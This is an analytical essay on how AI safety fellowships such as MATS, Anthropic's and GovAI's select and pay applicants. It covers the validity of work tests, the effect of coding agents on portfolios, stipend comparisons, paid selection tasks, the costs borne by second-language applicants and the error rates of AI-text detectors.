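In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS also compared its rubric with a five-hour take-home test that Anthropic and OpenAI used for a joint stream. Among the 87 people who completed it, the test result had a correlation of 0.05 with the rubric and 0.15 with the coding test, neither distinguishable from zero. These people had already passed several rounds of selection, which narrows the range again. The stream made six offers, so if each person used the full five hours, applicants spent about 73 hours on this test per offer.

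Medicine has the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data with the later performance of trainee doctors in five emergency medicine programmes and found that the usual selection factors did not correlate with performance. Their study, too, could follow only the people who got in.

Publication record does better at predicting whether fellows publish after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to the prediction in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. This is the most consistent signal for later publishing in the MATS data, but only those two cohorts had the measure. MATS also built and tested the cohort 8.0 model on the same 21 fellows, ten of whom had published. Nine random features could separate 21 people about as well as that model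 did (AUC 0.777).

Unsurprisingly, people who have published also go on to publish more. Many wrote their earlier papers during a doctorate or a paid job, so a publication record is poor evidence for the value of unpaid portfolios. The MATS data contain no direct test of whether a blog post or a replication predicts good research.

### What AI agents do to portfolios

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, make public code easier to produce and harder to attribute. *AgenTag* (2026) warns that the account submitting a change on GitHub no longer reliably shows whether a person or an agent wrote it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of 12 agents, using snapshots from December 2024 to April 2026. A substantial share of the activity it found came from agents that earlier surveys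 could not detect.

Software that detects AI agents' work can help, but a selector would be unwise to rely on it when looking at one newcomer's repository. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It also warns that people can make agents' work look human, and that contributions labelled "human" in a widely used dataset may have had AI help.

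Research on job applications gives a better idea of what happens when a signal becomes easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for jobs. Before large language models, employers would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they would not. In a simulation where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

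*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same site after it gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews.

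AI agents probably reduce the value of a replication less than that of a cover letter, because a reader can run the code and directing agents well is now part of the job. But a replication no longer shows sustained effort, since a repository that once took 300 hours may now take a weekend. Evidence of sustained effort was the best argument for requiring portfolios.

If selectors come to distrust portfolios and shift to work histories, as employers on Freelancer.com did, newcomers without relevant jobs or degrees will lose the one kind of evidence of ability they could build alone. A programme can prevent this by asking applicants to explain their work. Fifteen minutes of questions about why they chose a method, what failed and what they would check next will usually show whether they understand a project, even if they didn't write the code themselves.

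### How long a test should be, and how people exceed the cap

Most of a test's value comes from its first hour or so. The taste test had two parts, and MATS found that the scores on them correlated at 0.64. If we treat the parts as equivalent, a standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of a longer test, meaning how closely two versions of it would agree:

reliability = k × 0.64 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.64)

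Here k is the number of parts. One part has a reliability of 0.64, two together have 0.78 and four have 0.88. A test's correlation with anything else grows with the square root of its reliability, so two parts predict about 10% better than one, and four parts only 17% better. The MATS figures are consistent with this, since the first part alone had the same AUC as the whole test. MATS suggests cutting the test to one part to save applicants' time.

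An unenforced time cap is arguably worse than none, because honest applicants with little time stop at 90 minutes while others work all weekend. Applicants can exceed a cap in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| How applicants get extra time or help | What the programme can do |
|---|---|
| Read the task days before starting | Show it only when the applicant presses start |
| Work for longer and report the permitted time | Record the opening and submission times automatically |
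| Take the test more than once | Count the first attempt |
| Ask a friend or an AI tool for the answer | Discuss the answer with the applicant afterwards |
| Practise on leaked tasks | Publish two old tasks with marked answers for everyone |

When people had taken the coding test more than once, the MATS analysis of added signals used their best score.

Programmes need a clear rule on AI tools. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing them had almost the same average score as the people given the top grade. If MATS had missed them and given them all that grade, they would have made up three in ten of the people who received it. A simple ban rewards people who can hide their AI use, so it is better to allow AI tools and choose a task where they give little advantage. For example, the programme could give everyone the same AI-written analysis of an experiment, with several flaws in it,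 and ask which flaw matters most and how to test for it. Agents may learn to do this well, so the programme should try each new task on current models before using it.

A strict time limit is hard on a parent whose child wakes up halfway through. The programme can let people choose their own start time within two weeks and split the task into two 45-minute sittings with different questions, so that nobody can research the second set during the break. It should also let people work unobserved, since Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched while coding raised stress and lowered performance. A time limit on the task doesn't limit preparation, as the Brazilian exam showed, but published examples at least give everyone the same material to practise on.

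### A three-hour design

The following design is for an invented programme with 1,000 applicants and 40 places. It keeps a role for portfolios but never requires one.

| Stage | People | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 1,000 | 45 minutes | 750 |
| Capped task | 200 | 90 minutes | 300 |
| Structured interview about the task | 80 | 45 minutes, including 15 to prepare | 60 |
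| Whole round | | At most 3 hours | 1,110 |

Applicants to this programme together spend about 28 hours per place, compared with an estimated 70 to 220 at MATS for summer 2026, even though this programme rejects a larger share of them. The saving comes mostly from dropping separate questions for each mentor. After the interview, each of the 80 finalists could name three mentors, who would all read the same task answer.

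The form has four parts:

- **Risks (10 minutes):** The applicant ranks a list of AI risks and gives two sentences of reasons.
- **A hard problem (20 minutes):** In 200 words, the applicant describes a difficult problem that took them at least a month, in any setting, and what they did when their first approach failed.
- **Jobs and courses (10 minutes):** The applicant lists paid work, coursework and other duties that taught them something relevant.
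- **One optional artefact (5 minutes):** The applicant links to one piece of work and says which parts they did and which tools they used. Reports from a job and course projects count as much as public ones.

The second part provides some of the evidence of persistence that a portfolio would. Reviewers should score its reasoning on the same scale wherever the work took place, so that someone who traced an error through a tax office's records can score as highly as someone who replicated a paper. The task tests relevant reasoning directly, so the form doesn't need the MATS rubric's penalty for distant experience. The risk question should carry little weight, because people can learn the expected answer.

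Of the 200 places on the capped task, 150 go to the people with the highest form scores. Another 30 go to people whose form fell short but whose artefact impressed a reviewer. The artefact has no further effect, so a person with 400 free hours gains a chance to take the task but no advantage in it. The programme should announce this rule in advance and keep to it. Some reviewers will want to look at the artefacts again when two finalists are close, but the earlier example of strong pools suggests that free time distorts portfolios most in those cases.

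The last 20 places go to people drawn at random from everyone else. Their results give the programme data that MATS lacks on how rejected applicants would have done. Reviewers shouldn't know who came in this way. If none of the 20 would have earned an interview, the share of rejected applicants who would have is probably below 14%. After five rounds (100 people) with the same result, it is probably below 3%. If several of the 20 do well, the form is screening out the wrong people.

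The final choice is based on the task and an interview in which two interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers separately. If staff spend ten minutes on each form, two readers each spend 15 minutes on each task, and two interviewers each spend 45 minutes on each interview, the round takes about 387 hours of staff time, or nearly ten hours per place. A programme that doesn't have that much staff time should cut the number of people who take the task before it asks the rest to do more.

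## Paying people before and after they are accepted

A shorter selection process takes less of applicants' time, but newcomers still need an income while they learn enough to pass it. Funders and programmes can pay them during study, a selection task, a part-time project or a full-time fellowship, or after the fellowship ends. Most of the pay that programmes advertise is for the full-time fellowship or the period after it, when the person has already won a place.

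### Grants for study or a career change

A study grant pays someone before any programme has accepted them. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund have both paid individuals to retrain for AI safety work. Such a grant can take the place of savings while someone builds a first portfolio. A stipend that starts on acceptance comes too late for this, because applicants need the portfolio to get in.

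Study grants are expensive. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 works out at $40 an hour, so 300 hours of portfolio work would cost $12,000. Paying that amount to all 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 would cost $26.4 million. A funder therefore has to choose among applicants, and to choose well it needs the evidence of ability that the grants were supposed to help people produce.

Some people's grants would be much cheaper if they covered living costs instead of paying by the hour. The hypothetical graduate in a low-wage country, who lives on $400 a month, could do the 300 hours full time in seven and a half weeks for about $700, plus $300 for computing and internet data. The hypothetical engineer would need about $8,700 for the same period and would have to leave a job. So $12,000 would support twelve such graduates or one engineer.

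In 2018, the OpenAI Scholars program gave people a stipend to study deep learning full time for three months. Each scholar also got $25,000 in cloud computing credits and at least an hour a week with a mentor, and was expected to write a weekly blog post about what they had learned. In effect, OpenAI was paying people to build a portfolio, but the full-time requirement still excluded anyone who couldn't leave a job.

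The nearest current scheme is for people much further along. The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, has a track called Bridge for people who, MATS says, "need a dedicated runway to build a credible AI safety portfolio". But they must already have research expertise, and the Residency takes at most 30 people a year across all its tracks. According to MATS, applicants whose best work is confidential can ask referees to vouch for it, which helps career changers who could not include that work in an ordinary public portfolio.

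### Paid selection tasks

Some programmes pay applicants before deciding whether to accept them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, runs fellowships in London and Washington. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, applicants first submit a written application, and some then take an automated reasoning assessment of about 20 minutes. GovAI pays those who reach the second round to do a remote work test. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* sets out the same order. The MATS Residency gives shortlisted applicants either an interview or a paid work test, depending on their track.

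GovAI's order, with unpaid stages before paid ones, makes sense because the unpaid stages are short and the money goes to people who have a real chance and are about to spend substantial time. The payment covers hours the process already demands, and it helps people who would have to turn down paid work to do the test. It doesn't help people who have no free hours that week; they need a choice of dates.

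A flat fee of $300 is worth far more to the graduate than to the engineer. Paying everyone the same amount is reasonable because the people with the least money gain the most and nobody has to disclose their income. Some applicants hold visas that restrict paid work, so a programme should let people decline the money and still take the test.

Programmes already spend money at this stage in other ways. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends someone it later accepts. This is a sensible way to find people whom advertisements miss, but the money goes to applicants' contacts. With $1,000, Pivotal could pay three finalists $300 each.

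### Part-time paid projects

People with jobs or children often can't use study grants or fellowships, since both usually assume full-time work. Part-time paid projects would suit them best but seem to be the scarcest form of pay. SPAR's part-time projects are unpaid. MATS sometimes allows 20 hours a week instead of 40, at half the stipend ($800 a week for winter 2027), but only for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. People who need a J-1 (exchange) visa can't take this option in the United States.

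A paid part-time project could cost very little. At $40 an hour, 40 hours of work spread over eight weeks would cost $1,600, the same as one week of the MATS stipend, so the stipend for one twelve-week fellow would fund twelve such projects. The work would take five hours a week, which the engineer can just manage. For the graduate, $1,600 is four months' living costs, enough to cover the project and a good deal of further study. For the engineer, it is about 27 hours' wages, perhaps enough for a babysitter on Saturday mornings.

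Small paid projects are the main answer to the objection that funding unproven people is risky. An organiser who pays for a small piece of work can set the question, the deadline and the rules on AI tools, then check the result. They can also see how the person responds to criticism, which a finished repository doesn't show. If a programme pays 100 people $300 for a task and gives the best twelve a $1,600 project, it spends $49,200 and never risks more than $1,900 on one person. Giving twelve untested people a full stipend of $19,200 each would cost $230,400.

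Some risk remains, because a good eight-week project is weak evidence of how someone would do in a year of research. Supervision also costs money. Half an hour of mentoring a week for each of the twelve comes to 48 hours over the eight weeks, and mentors' time may well be harder to find than the $19,200.

### Full-time stipends

MATS has advertised a different stipend for each of several rounds in 2026. The summer 2026 round offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, or $1,250 a week. The ten-week autumn round offered $5,000 a month, which is the same weekly rate if a month means four weeks. The winter 2027 rate is $1,600 a week, which comes to $6,400 for a four-week month or $19,200 for twelve weeks. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel in each round, so the winter rate is a real increase of 28%.

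The Anthropic Fellows Program, which pairs people with the company's researchers for four months, pays far more. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain for the rounds starting in May and July 2026. According to a repost of its job advertisement, the Economics & Policy workstream starting in January 2027 will pay $4,615 and £3,440, though it is unclear whether other workstreams will pay the same. Over a full year, the lower dollar rate would be about $200,000. Fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them.

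In the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, outside researchers work with OpenAI mentors from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) promises a monthly stipend but gives its terms only in the application form. Including a figure in the announcement would help people decide whether they can afford to apply.

The *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month. The British programmes pay less. LASR Labs covers food and flights and pays a stipend, which it has raised from £11,000 in summer 2026. Pivotal pays senior fellows a higher rate. ERA in Cambridge offers ten weeks of research and covers lodging. GovAI pays a salary, according to HeySuccess's repost of the London advertisement, while the others pay stipends.

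| Programme and round | Length | Pay | Pay per week | Help with housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $1,600 | Housing provided |
| *Astra Fellowship*, 2026 | 5 months | $42,000 | About $1,940 | – |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | About $67,000 | $3,850 | – |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | Comes out of the stipend |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | £1,000 | Lodging provided |
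| GovAI, London, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | £1,000 | – |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 if senior | £667 or £889 | £2,000 for people from outside London |

The weekly rates aren't directly comparable. A LASR fellow has to pay thirteen weeks of London rent out of the £15,000, while an ERA fellow doesn't have to pay for lodging out of the £10,000. Tax also varies. MATS treats its stipend as a private grant and warns fellows that they may owe tax on it in their country of residence.

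These stipends remove the barrier of lost income for most people who get in. If the engineer took twelve weeks' leave for MATS, they would lose $28,800 in wages and receive $19,200. The household's ordinary costs over those weeks would be about $13,800, so the family could pay its bills. The engineer would still be $9,600 worse off, and would lose much more if their employer didn't hold the job.

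A stipend can't widen the group of people able to win it. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, published papers or earlier machine-learning experience for the January 2027 round, but for the 2026 rounds it said strong candidates may have a record of open-source contributions. LASR tells applicants that it will give them "a published result and evidence that you can do research", but only people who already have enough evidence to be chosen are paid to build that portfolio.

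### Dependants, extensions and gaps

Short fellowships are hardest on people who support someone else. A parent whose fellowship ends in August still has to pay rent in September, while a student can go home until the next fellowship begins.

A fellow who finishes Pivotal on 28 August 2026 without an extension and joins LASR on 11 January 2027 would go more than 19 weeks without pay. Spread over the 28 weeks from the start of Pivotal to the start of LASR, the £6,000 comes to £214 a week. The fellow must also apply to LASR by 20 September and wait until November to hear, so they would spend much of the autumn unsure whether to look for another job.

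Paid extensions are the main remedy. After the winter 2027 round, MATS will pay extension fellows $7,680 a month for six to twelve months, or at least $46,080 in total. MATS says that about 80% of the fellows who apply are accepted and that extension work typically starts about two weeks after the main programme. Fellows can work remotely if their mentor agrees, which may matter more to a parent than the extra money. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and reports that it accepted about 90% in its last cohort. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes funded positions of six months or more, though only for its top fellows.

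The odds of an extension are good, but the decision comes too late for people who need to plan. A MATS fellow needs a strong project and a mentor's endorsement to extend, and neither exists before the programme begins. The engineer therefore has to ask an employer for leave without knowing whether it will last three months or nine. A programme could reduce this risk by promising a month's pay to anyone who applies for an extension and doesn't get one. At the winter 2027 rate, that would cost MATS $128,000 for every 100 people who apply to extend, or nearly seven stipends. The MATS Residency sets a precedent by giving each resident four to eight weeks of transition support at the end.

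Flexible terms cost less than that. MATS considers remote participation case by case and mentions family obligations as a possible reason. GovAI sometimes adjusts its London fellowship for senior professionals, and in its Washington advertisement it invites people to write in if the pay is a barrier. These offers are decent, but the applicant has to ask for an exception, usually while hoping to make a good impression. A programme that published its standard adjustments (20 hours a week, remote weeks, a childcare allowance) would hear from people who don't like to ask for exceptions.

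### Whether pay changes who enters

Internships offer some evidence of how unpaid work affects access to careers. The Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, estimated in 2018 that living in London during an unpaid internship cost a single person at least £1,019 a month. In a survey it published in 2025, 55% of recent graduates from middle-class families had done an internship, compared with 36% of those from working-class families. The gap is consistent with unpaid work shutting people out, but doesn't prove it, because the figures include paid internships, and middle-class graduates may also have better contacts and know earlier that internships matter.

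*Undergraduate Student-Faculty Research Partnerships Affect Student Retention* (Nagda, Gregerman and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment comparing students who joined a research scheme at the University of Michigan with a control group. Taking part helped most to keep students enrolled among those at greatest risk of leaving, including African American students. That is a good reason to open research places to people without research experience, but the experiment did not test the effect of paying them.

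Experiments that vary the payment are more useful, though their settings are less like AI safety research. In *The Selection of Talent*, Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021) worked with an employer in Ethiopia and offered some job-seekers a small payment to apply. The payment attracted more talented applicants. Their model explains this by the cost of applying, which was large and tended to be higher for abler people, the opposite of Spence's condition. Local recruiters underestimated how much the payment would help.

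This is probably the best evidence for paying applicants to AI safety programmes, but the two groups of applicants differ. An Ethiopian job-seeker may struggle to pay a bus fare, while many MATS applicants already have well-paid work or a funded degree. The result should apply best to people for whom $300 is a lot of money.

Two further experiments test whether pay attracts people who don't care about the work. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a recruitment drive for public-sector jobs in Mexico that advertised different salaries at randomly chosen sites. The higher salary, 5,000 pesos a month instead of 3,750, drew applicants with higher IQ scores and no less interest in public service. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied recruitment for a new job as a village health promoter in Uganda. There, higher expected earnings drew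 more applicants but put off the most socially motivated people, the kind who stayed longer and did the job better.

The difference may lie in what applicants already knew. The Ugandan job was new, and people took high pay to mean that it did less for the community. Someone who has read about AI safety for two years won't learn much about the field from the size of a stipend, but someone who sees an advertisement for $3,850 a week on a jobs site might well take it for an ordinary, well-paid AI job. A programme that raises its pay should therefore probably say more about what the work is for, especially when it advertises outside the usual channels.

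The worry is smaller for a selection task because the payment is small and most applicants never receive it. If 300 of 2,203 applicants each received $300, the average payment per applicant would be about $41. That could tempt someone who earns $3 an hour to submit a form written by an AI model, but they would rarely pass a competent screen. The programme should pay only for tasks that meet a basic standard of effort, and publish that standard beforehand.

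### What it costs to pay finalists

Paying 300 finalists $300 each costs $90,000, enough to fund about 4.7 twelve-week places at $19,200 per stipend. That seems like a bad trade for a programme that rejects good people every round.

However, the comparison makes places look cheaper than they are, because a stipend is only part of what each one costs. MATS allows technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in winter 2027. With three months at the full allowance, a place costs $67,200 before housing, meals, travel and staff, and the $90,000 pays for only 1.3 places. Perhaps few fellows use the whole allowance, so the real number is between 1.3 and 4.7.

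The places a programme gives up would have gone to the people it ranked lowest among those accepted. What it gains is that some finalists who would have dropped out now finish the task, and a few of them win places from weaker fellows. Suppose each of these is worth half as much again to the field as the fellow they replace. The programme then needs this many of them to break even:

fellows needed = places given up ÷ 0.5

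With 4.7 places given up, it needs about nine such fellows. With 1.3, it needs about three.

An organiser can check whether that is realistic by counting the finalists who don't hand in the task. Suppose a programme with 120 places invites 300 people, and 15 never submit. If a $300 payment would have led all 15 to finish, and they did as well as everyone else, 40% of them, or six people, would win places. That is enough to justify paying everyone under the fuller costing, but not if only the stipend is counted. If only three people drop out, paying everyone can't be worth it on these grounds, since about one of them would get in.

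The case for the payment is much stronger if it goes only to people who want it. If a third of the finalists claimed the $300, the cost would fall to $30,000, or 1.6 stipends, and the programme would need about three extra fellows even on the less favourable costing. Finalists could claim it by ticking a box that only the person making the payments sees. Some people who need the money still won't claim it and some who don't need it will, but that seems acceptable.

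The number of missing tasks underestimates the harm, because the engineer who finishes the task at midnight may do it badly. But $300 doesn't give anyone a free evening, so a programme with $90,000 and a fifteen-hour selection process should shorten the process before paying applicants to complete it. In the invented three-hour design, 200 people take a 90-minute task. Paying each of them $100 would cost $20,000, slightly more than one stipend, and would be more per hour than the engineer earns.

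There is also a fairness argument for paying applicants, which holds even if payment doesn't lead to better fellows. In a large round, people who receive no offer do most of the application work, and a programme that asks for a day of skilled labour should arguably pay for it, as it pays its staff. I can't compare this numerically with 1.3 places, and a funder who cares only about research output will give it little weight.

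### If there are no more jobs

Critics can also say that money for newcomers is wasted while the number of jobs stays the same. The programmes' own figures don't settle whether the field is filling up. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Eric, who circulated the autumn 2026 call for MATS on a mailing list, gave 80% for those who graduated before 2025. According to Anthropic's page for the 2026 rounds, over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from the company, and according to its page for January 2027, over 35% joined. The later figure in each pair may be lower because recent alumni have had less time to find work, and because Anthropic's first figure counts offers while its second counts fellows who joined.

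If the critics are right that the number of jobs is fixed, each extra fellow who finds work in the field takes a job that another trained person would have filled, and the field gains only the difference in how well the two would do it. That weakens the case for more places more than the case for paid tasks. A programme that gives up two places to choose better people loses almost nothing, because there were no extra jobs for those two to fill.

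This objection applies more to study grants than to other forms of pay, because grants add to the number of people competing. An applicant with a grant, a good portfolio and a 5.7% chance of getting into MATS may still end the year without a place. Grants are easier to defend if they pay for learning skills that are in demand elsewhere, such as machine-learning engineering, so that people the field doesn't hire can still use those skills to earn a living.

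## Applicants who write English as a second language

A programme that pays every finalist $300 for the same task pays people who work in a second language less per hour, because reading the material and writing the answer take them longer. They also need longer for the unpaid work before that, such as writing blog posts and application essays, or reading papers before starting a replication.

### Extra hours

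The best measurements come from environmental science. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities in 2021, all of whom had published at least one first-author paper in English. Participants reported how long their latest reading, draft and talk had taken. Amano and colleagues compared British and Nigerian researchers, whom they treated as native speakers, with researchers from countries where English proficiency is moderate (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) or low (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal).

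| | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 47% | 91% |
| Extra time to draft a paper | – | 51% | 30% |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | – | 94% | 38% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14% | 38% | 36% |
| Journals often or always ask them to improve the English | 3% | 43% | 43% |

The figures for reading, drafting and rejection are for researchers with only one English-language paper, who most resemble newcomers. Respondents thought they could have done the same work in their first language faster than native English speakers did it in theirs. This suggests that English is the cause, though nobody had written the first-language version. The drafting gap disappears among experienced researchers, perhaps because some people who struggled had left. The survey also excludes everyone who never published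 a first paper in English, so it probably understates the problem. But all the figures are self-reported, and respondents themselves judged that their English had caused the rejections. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* also relies on researchers' own estimates, which put the extra work for Colombian scientists at about 97 hours per article.

Suppose a 300-hour portfolio includes 60 hours of reading and 60 of writing. At the rates in the table, someone in the moderate group would need 58 more hours, and someone in the low group 72 more. The invented graduate in a low-wage country, who has ten free hours a week, would finish about seven weeks later. The fellow who spent 20 to 25 hours on stream questions for MATS would have needed another 6 to 13 hours in the same week.

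Paying an editor can save some of the time spent polishing English. Japanese researchers tended to pay professional editors, while researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal mostly neither paid an editor nor asked anyone to check their English as a favour. An applicant without savings or English-speaking friends has to do all of this work alone.

In *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) counted the publications of the same 908 people. The coefficients imply that, halfway through a typical career, non-native speakers had about a third fewer English-language papers than comparable native speakers. When the count included papers in other languages, the low-proficiency group had as many as native speakers and the moderate group had nearly a quarter more. A regression can't prove that English caused the shortfall,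 but a lack of ability or effort would not explain why it disappears when other languages are counted. An application form should invite work in any language, since a reader can get a usable machine translation in a minute.

### Unfamiliar style and weak thinking

The former editor also fears that readers mistake an unfamiliar style for worse reasoning, which is a separate problem from the time applicants spend. She accepts that stating assumptions and uncertainty has value, but calls these habits a local dialect of rationality that its speakers mistake for rationality itself. Someone trained elsewhere may show authority by drawing the material together into one account without visible hedging. An idiom translated word for word can also look like a vague idea.

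Her essay explains how this could happen but gives no case of a selector doing it. One way to test it is to give readers the same answer in two wordings, with each reader seeing only one. *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* reports a similar study, in which academics rated the "scientific quality" of abstracts in standard and non-standard academic English without being told anything about the authors' first languages. It found preliminary evidence of bias. However, the raters decided for themselves what scientific quality meant, so some may have marked an abstract down because they found it hard to follow.

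Peer review in computer science provides some evidence on the other side. According to *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences*, reviewers gave almost the same grades to teams with and without a native English speaker, even for presentation. They graded teams without one slightly higher for originality (0.65 against 0.60). But these data cover only accepted papers. If reviewers had been harsh about non-native English, the worst-affected papers would be missing, and the accepted ones would have had to be better in other ways. The higher originality grades would fit that, although one difference among several grades could be chance.

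Programmes that grade with a language model, as MATS did for its summer 2026 rubric, can run the test cheaply on every application. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a paper on AI peer reviewers, includes instructions for making the two versions. A model rewrites a paper once in native-sounding English and once as an experienced researcher might write it in a second language, with no grammatical errors and all the claims intact.

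The instructions for the second version also ask for slightly coarser "epistemic distinctions", meaning differences in how sure the writer is of each claim. The former editor describes a similar difference, but a grader may be right to mark this version down, because it gives less information about which claims are firm. A programme should therefore make two altered versions of each answer, one that changes only grammar and idiom and another that also removes the hedges. Lower marks for the first would show bias against the language. If only the second lost marks, that would show that the programme rewards explicit uncertainty. It could reasonably continue to do so, but it should tell applicants.

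Human readers would need to rate each of two versions about 63 times to detect a gap of half a standard deviation between them. At five minutes a rating, that is about ten and a half hours of staff time. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as long.

### Rules on AI help

Language models could remove much of the difficulty of writing in English, but for winter 2027, MATS forbids applicants to use them to write any part of the application unless a specific form or work test permits it. MATS monitors for their use and may disqualify people it catches. It is unclear from the rule whether translating or correcting one's own text counts as writing. In a note on her essay, the former editor says she used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help with the translation and that she reviewed and revised all the arguments. If she submitted the same text to MATS, she might be disqualified.

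The case for a ban is that reviewers learn little about an applicant from an answer composed by a model. But many people ignore bans. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, the detector GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Under such a ban, an honest second-language writer spends extra hours writing and competes with people who didn't.

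Applicants' essays improved after ChatGPT came out, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025, international applicants had improved about twice as much in these areas as domestic applicants. The gains in substance were smaller and harder to attribute to AI. This is a decent argument for letting applicants use AI to correct their English, since it narrows the language gap and leaves most of the differences in content visible.

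But using AI seems to have hurt applicants' chances. After adjusting for about 400 features of each application, Isley and colleagues estimate that the typical AI user's chance of admission was about 3.5 percentage points lower. They can't rule out that other differences between users and non-users contributed to the gap.

MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports a similar finding. The detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants for summer 2026 (37%). An applicant's highest score on any answer predicted who would go unranked with an AUC of 0.574 (confidence interval 0.539 to 0.607). On the question asking applicants to justify their ranking of AI risks, Pangram flagged the text of 430 people and judged the text of 1,546 to be human. Streams later ranked 5.1% of the first group and 9.7% of the second, a difference that is unlikely to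 be due to chance.

MATS's data don't include applicants' first language, so the lower scores for AI-written answers aren't evidence of bias against second-language writers. Weaker applicants of every background may rely on AI more, or the AI-written answers may have been worse. MATS says it can't tell whether reviewers penalised the text or the text deserved lower scores. A language model did the rubric grading, so staff dislike of AI prose can't easily explain the lower rubric scores.

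If the form asked for first language, MATS could compare flagged and unflagged applicants within each language group. Suppose streams penalized flagged text equally, whoever wrote it, but Pangram flagged second-language writers twice as often as first-language writers. Second-language writers would then be penalized twice as often, even if no reader was biased.

### What detectors get wrong

Much of the worry about AI-text detectors goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Many detectors of the time looked for text in which a language model could easily predict each next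 word, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When ChatGPT edited the TOEFL essays to make the word choices sound more native, the share labelled AI-generated fell to 12%.

The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Commercial detectors now do much better. Isley and colleagues tested two on essays from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by people. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher error rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. They also cite a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas that reported low error rates. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, but their test on old essays doesn't rely on the company's own accuracy claims.

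Two other tests in 2026 also found few false positives, but neither examined the writers' first language. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram's newest version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period when AI text should have been almost absent.

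In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free AI-text detectors on papers, application essays and other documents by non-native writers, both before and after a human editor had worked on them. On documents from before ChatGPT, the error rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing made some detectors more likely to flag a document as AI-written and others less likely. The study uses one cut-off for all 13, which probably explains some of the worst results, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Still, a small programme that uses a free detector without testing it could reject a large share of its second-language applicants by mistake.

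If Pangram were as accurate on MATS applications as on the old essays, it would have wrongly flagged about six of the 2,104 applicants. Even if short answers are several times harder to judge, most of the 772 must have submitted model-produced text. But GPTZero's "AI-written" label also covers text that a person wrote and a model rewrote. Someone who thinks a problem through in Portuguese and has a model translate the answer into English gets the same flag as someone who pasted the question into a model, so even a correct flag doesn't show the selector who did the thinking.

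### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are for the invented round of 1,000 applicants, in which 200 people take a 90-minute task and 80 have an interview.

| Remedy | Cost to the selector | How applicants can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow translation and editing by AI, if disclosed | 5 hours to compare 30 first drafts with the final answers | Have a model write the argument and then a rough "first draft" |
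| Replace essays with code or speech | 83 hours to hear five minutes from everyone | Let an agent write the code, or read out a script |
| Give extra time on the task | Almost nothing | Claim to be a second-language writer |
| Score content only | About 10 hours to test the rubric on two wordings | Ask a model which points the rubric will reward |
| Have staff review flagged text | 62 hours for 370 people at ten minutes each | Reword AI text until the detector passes it |

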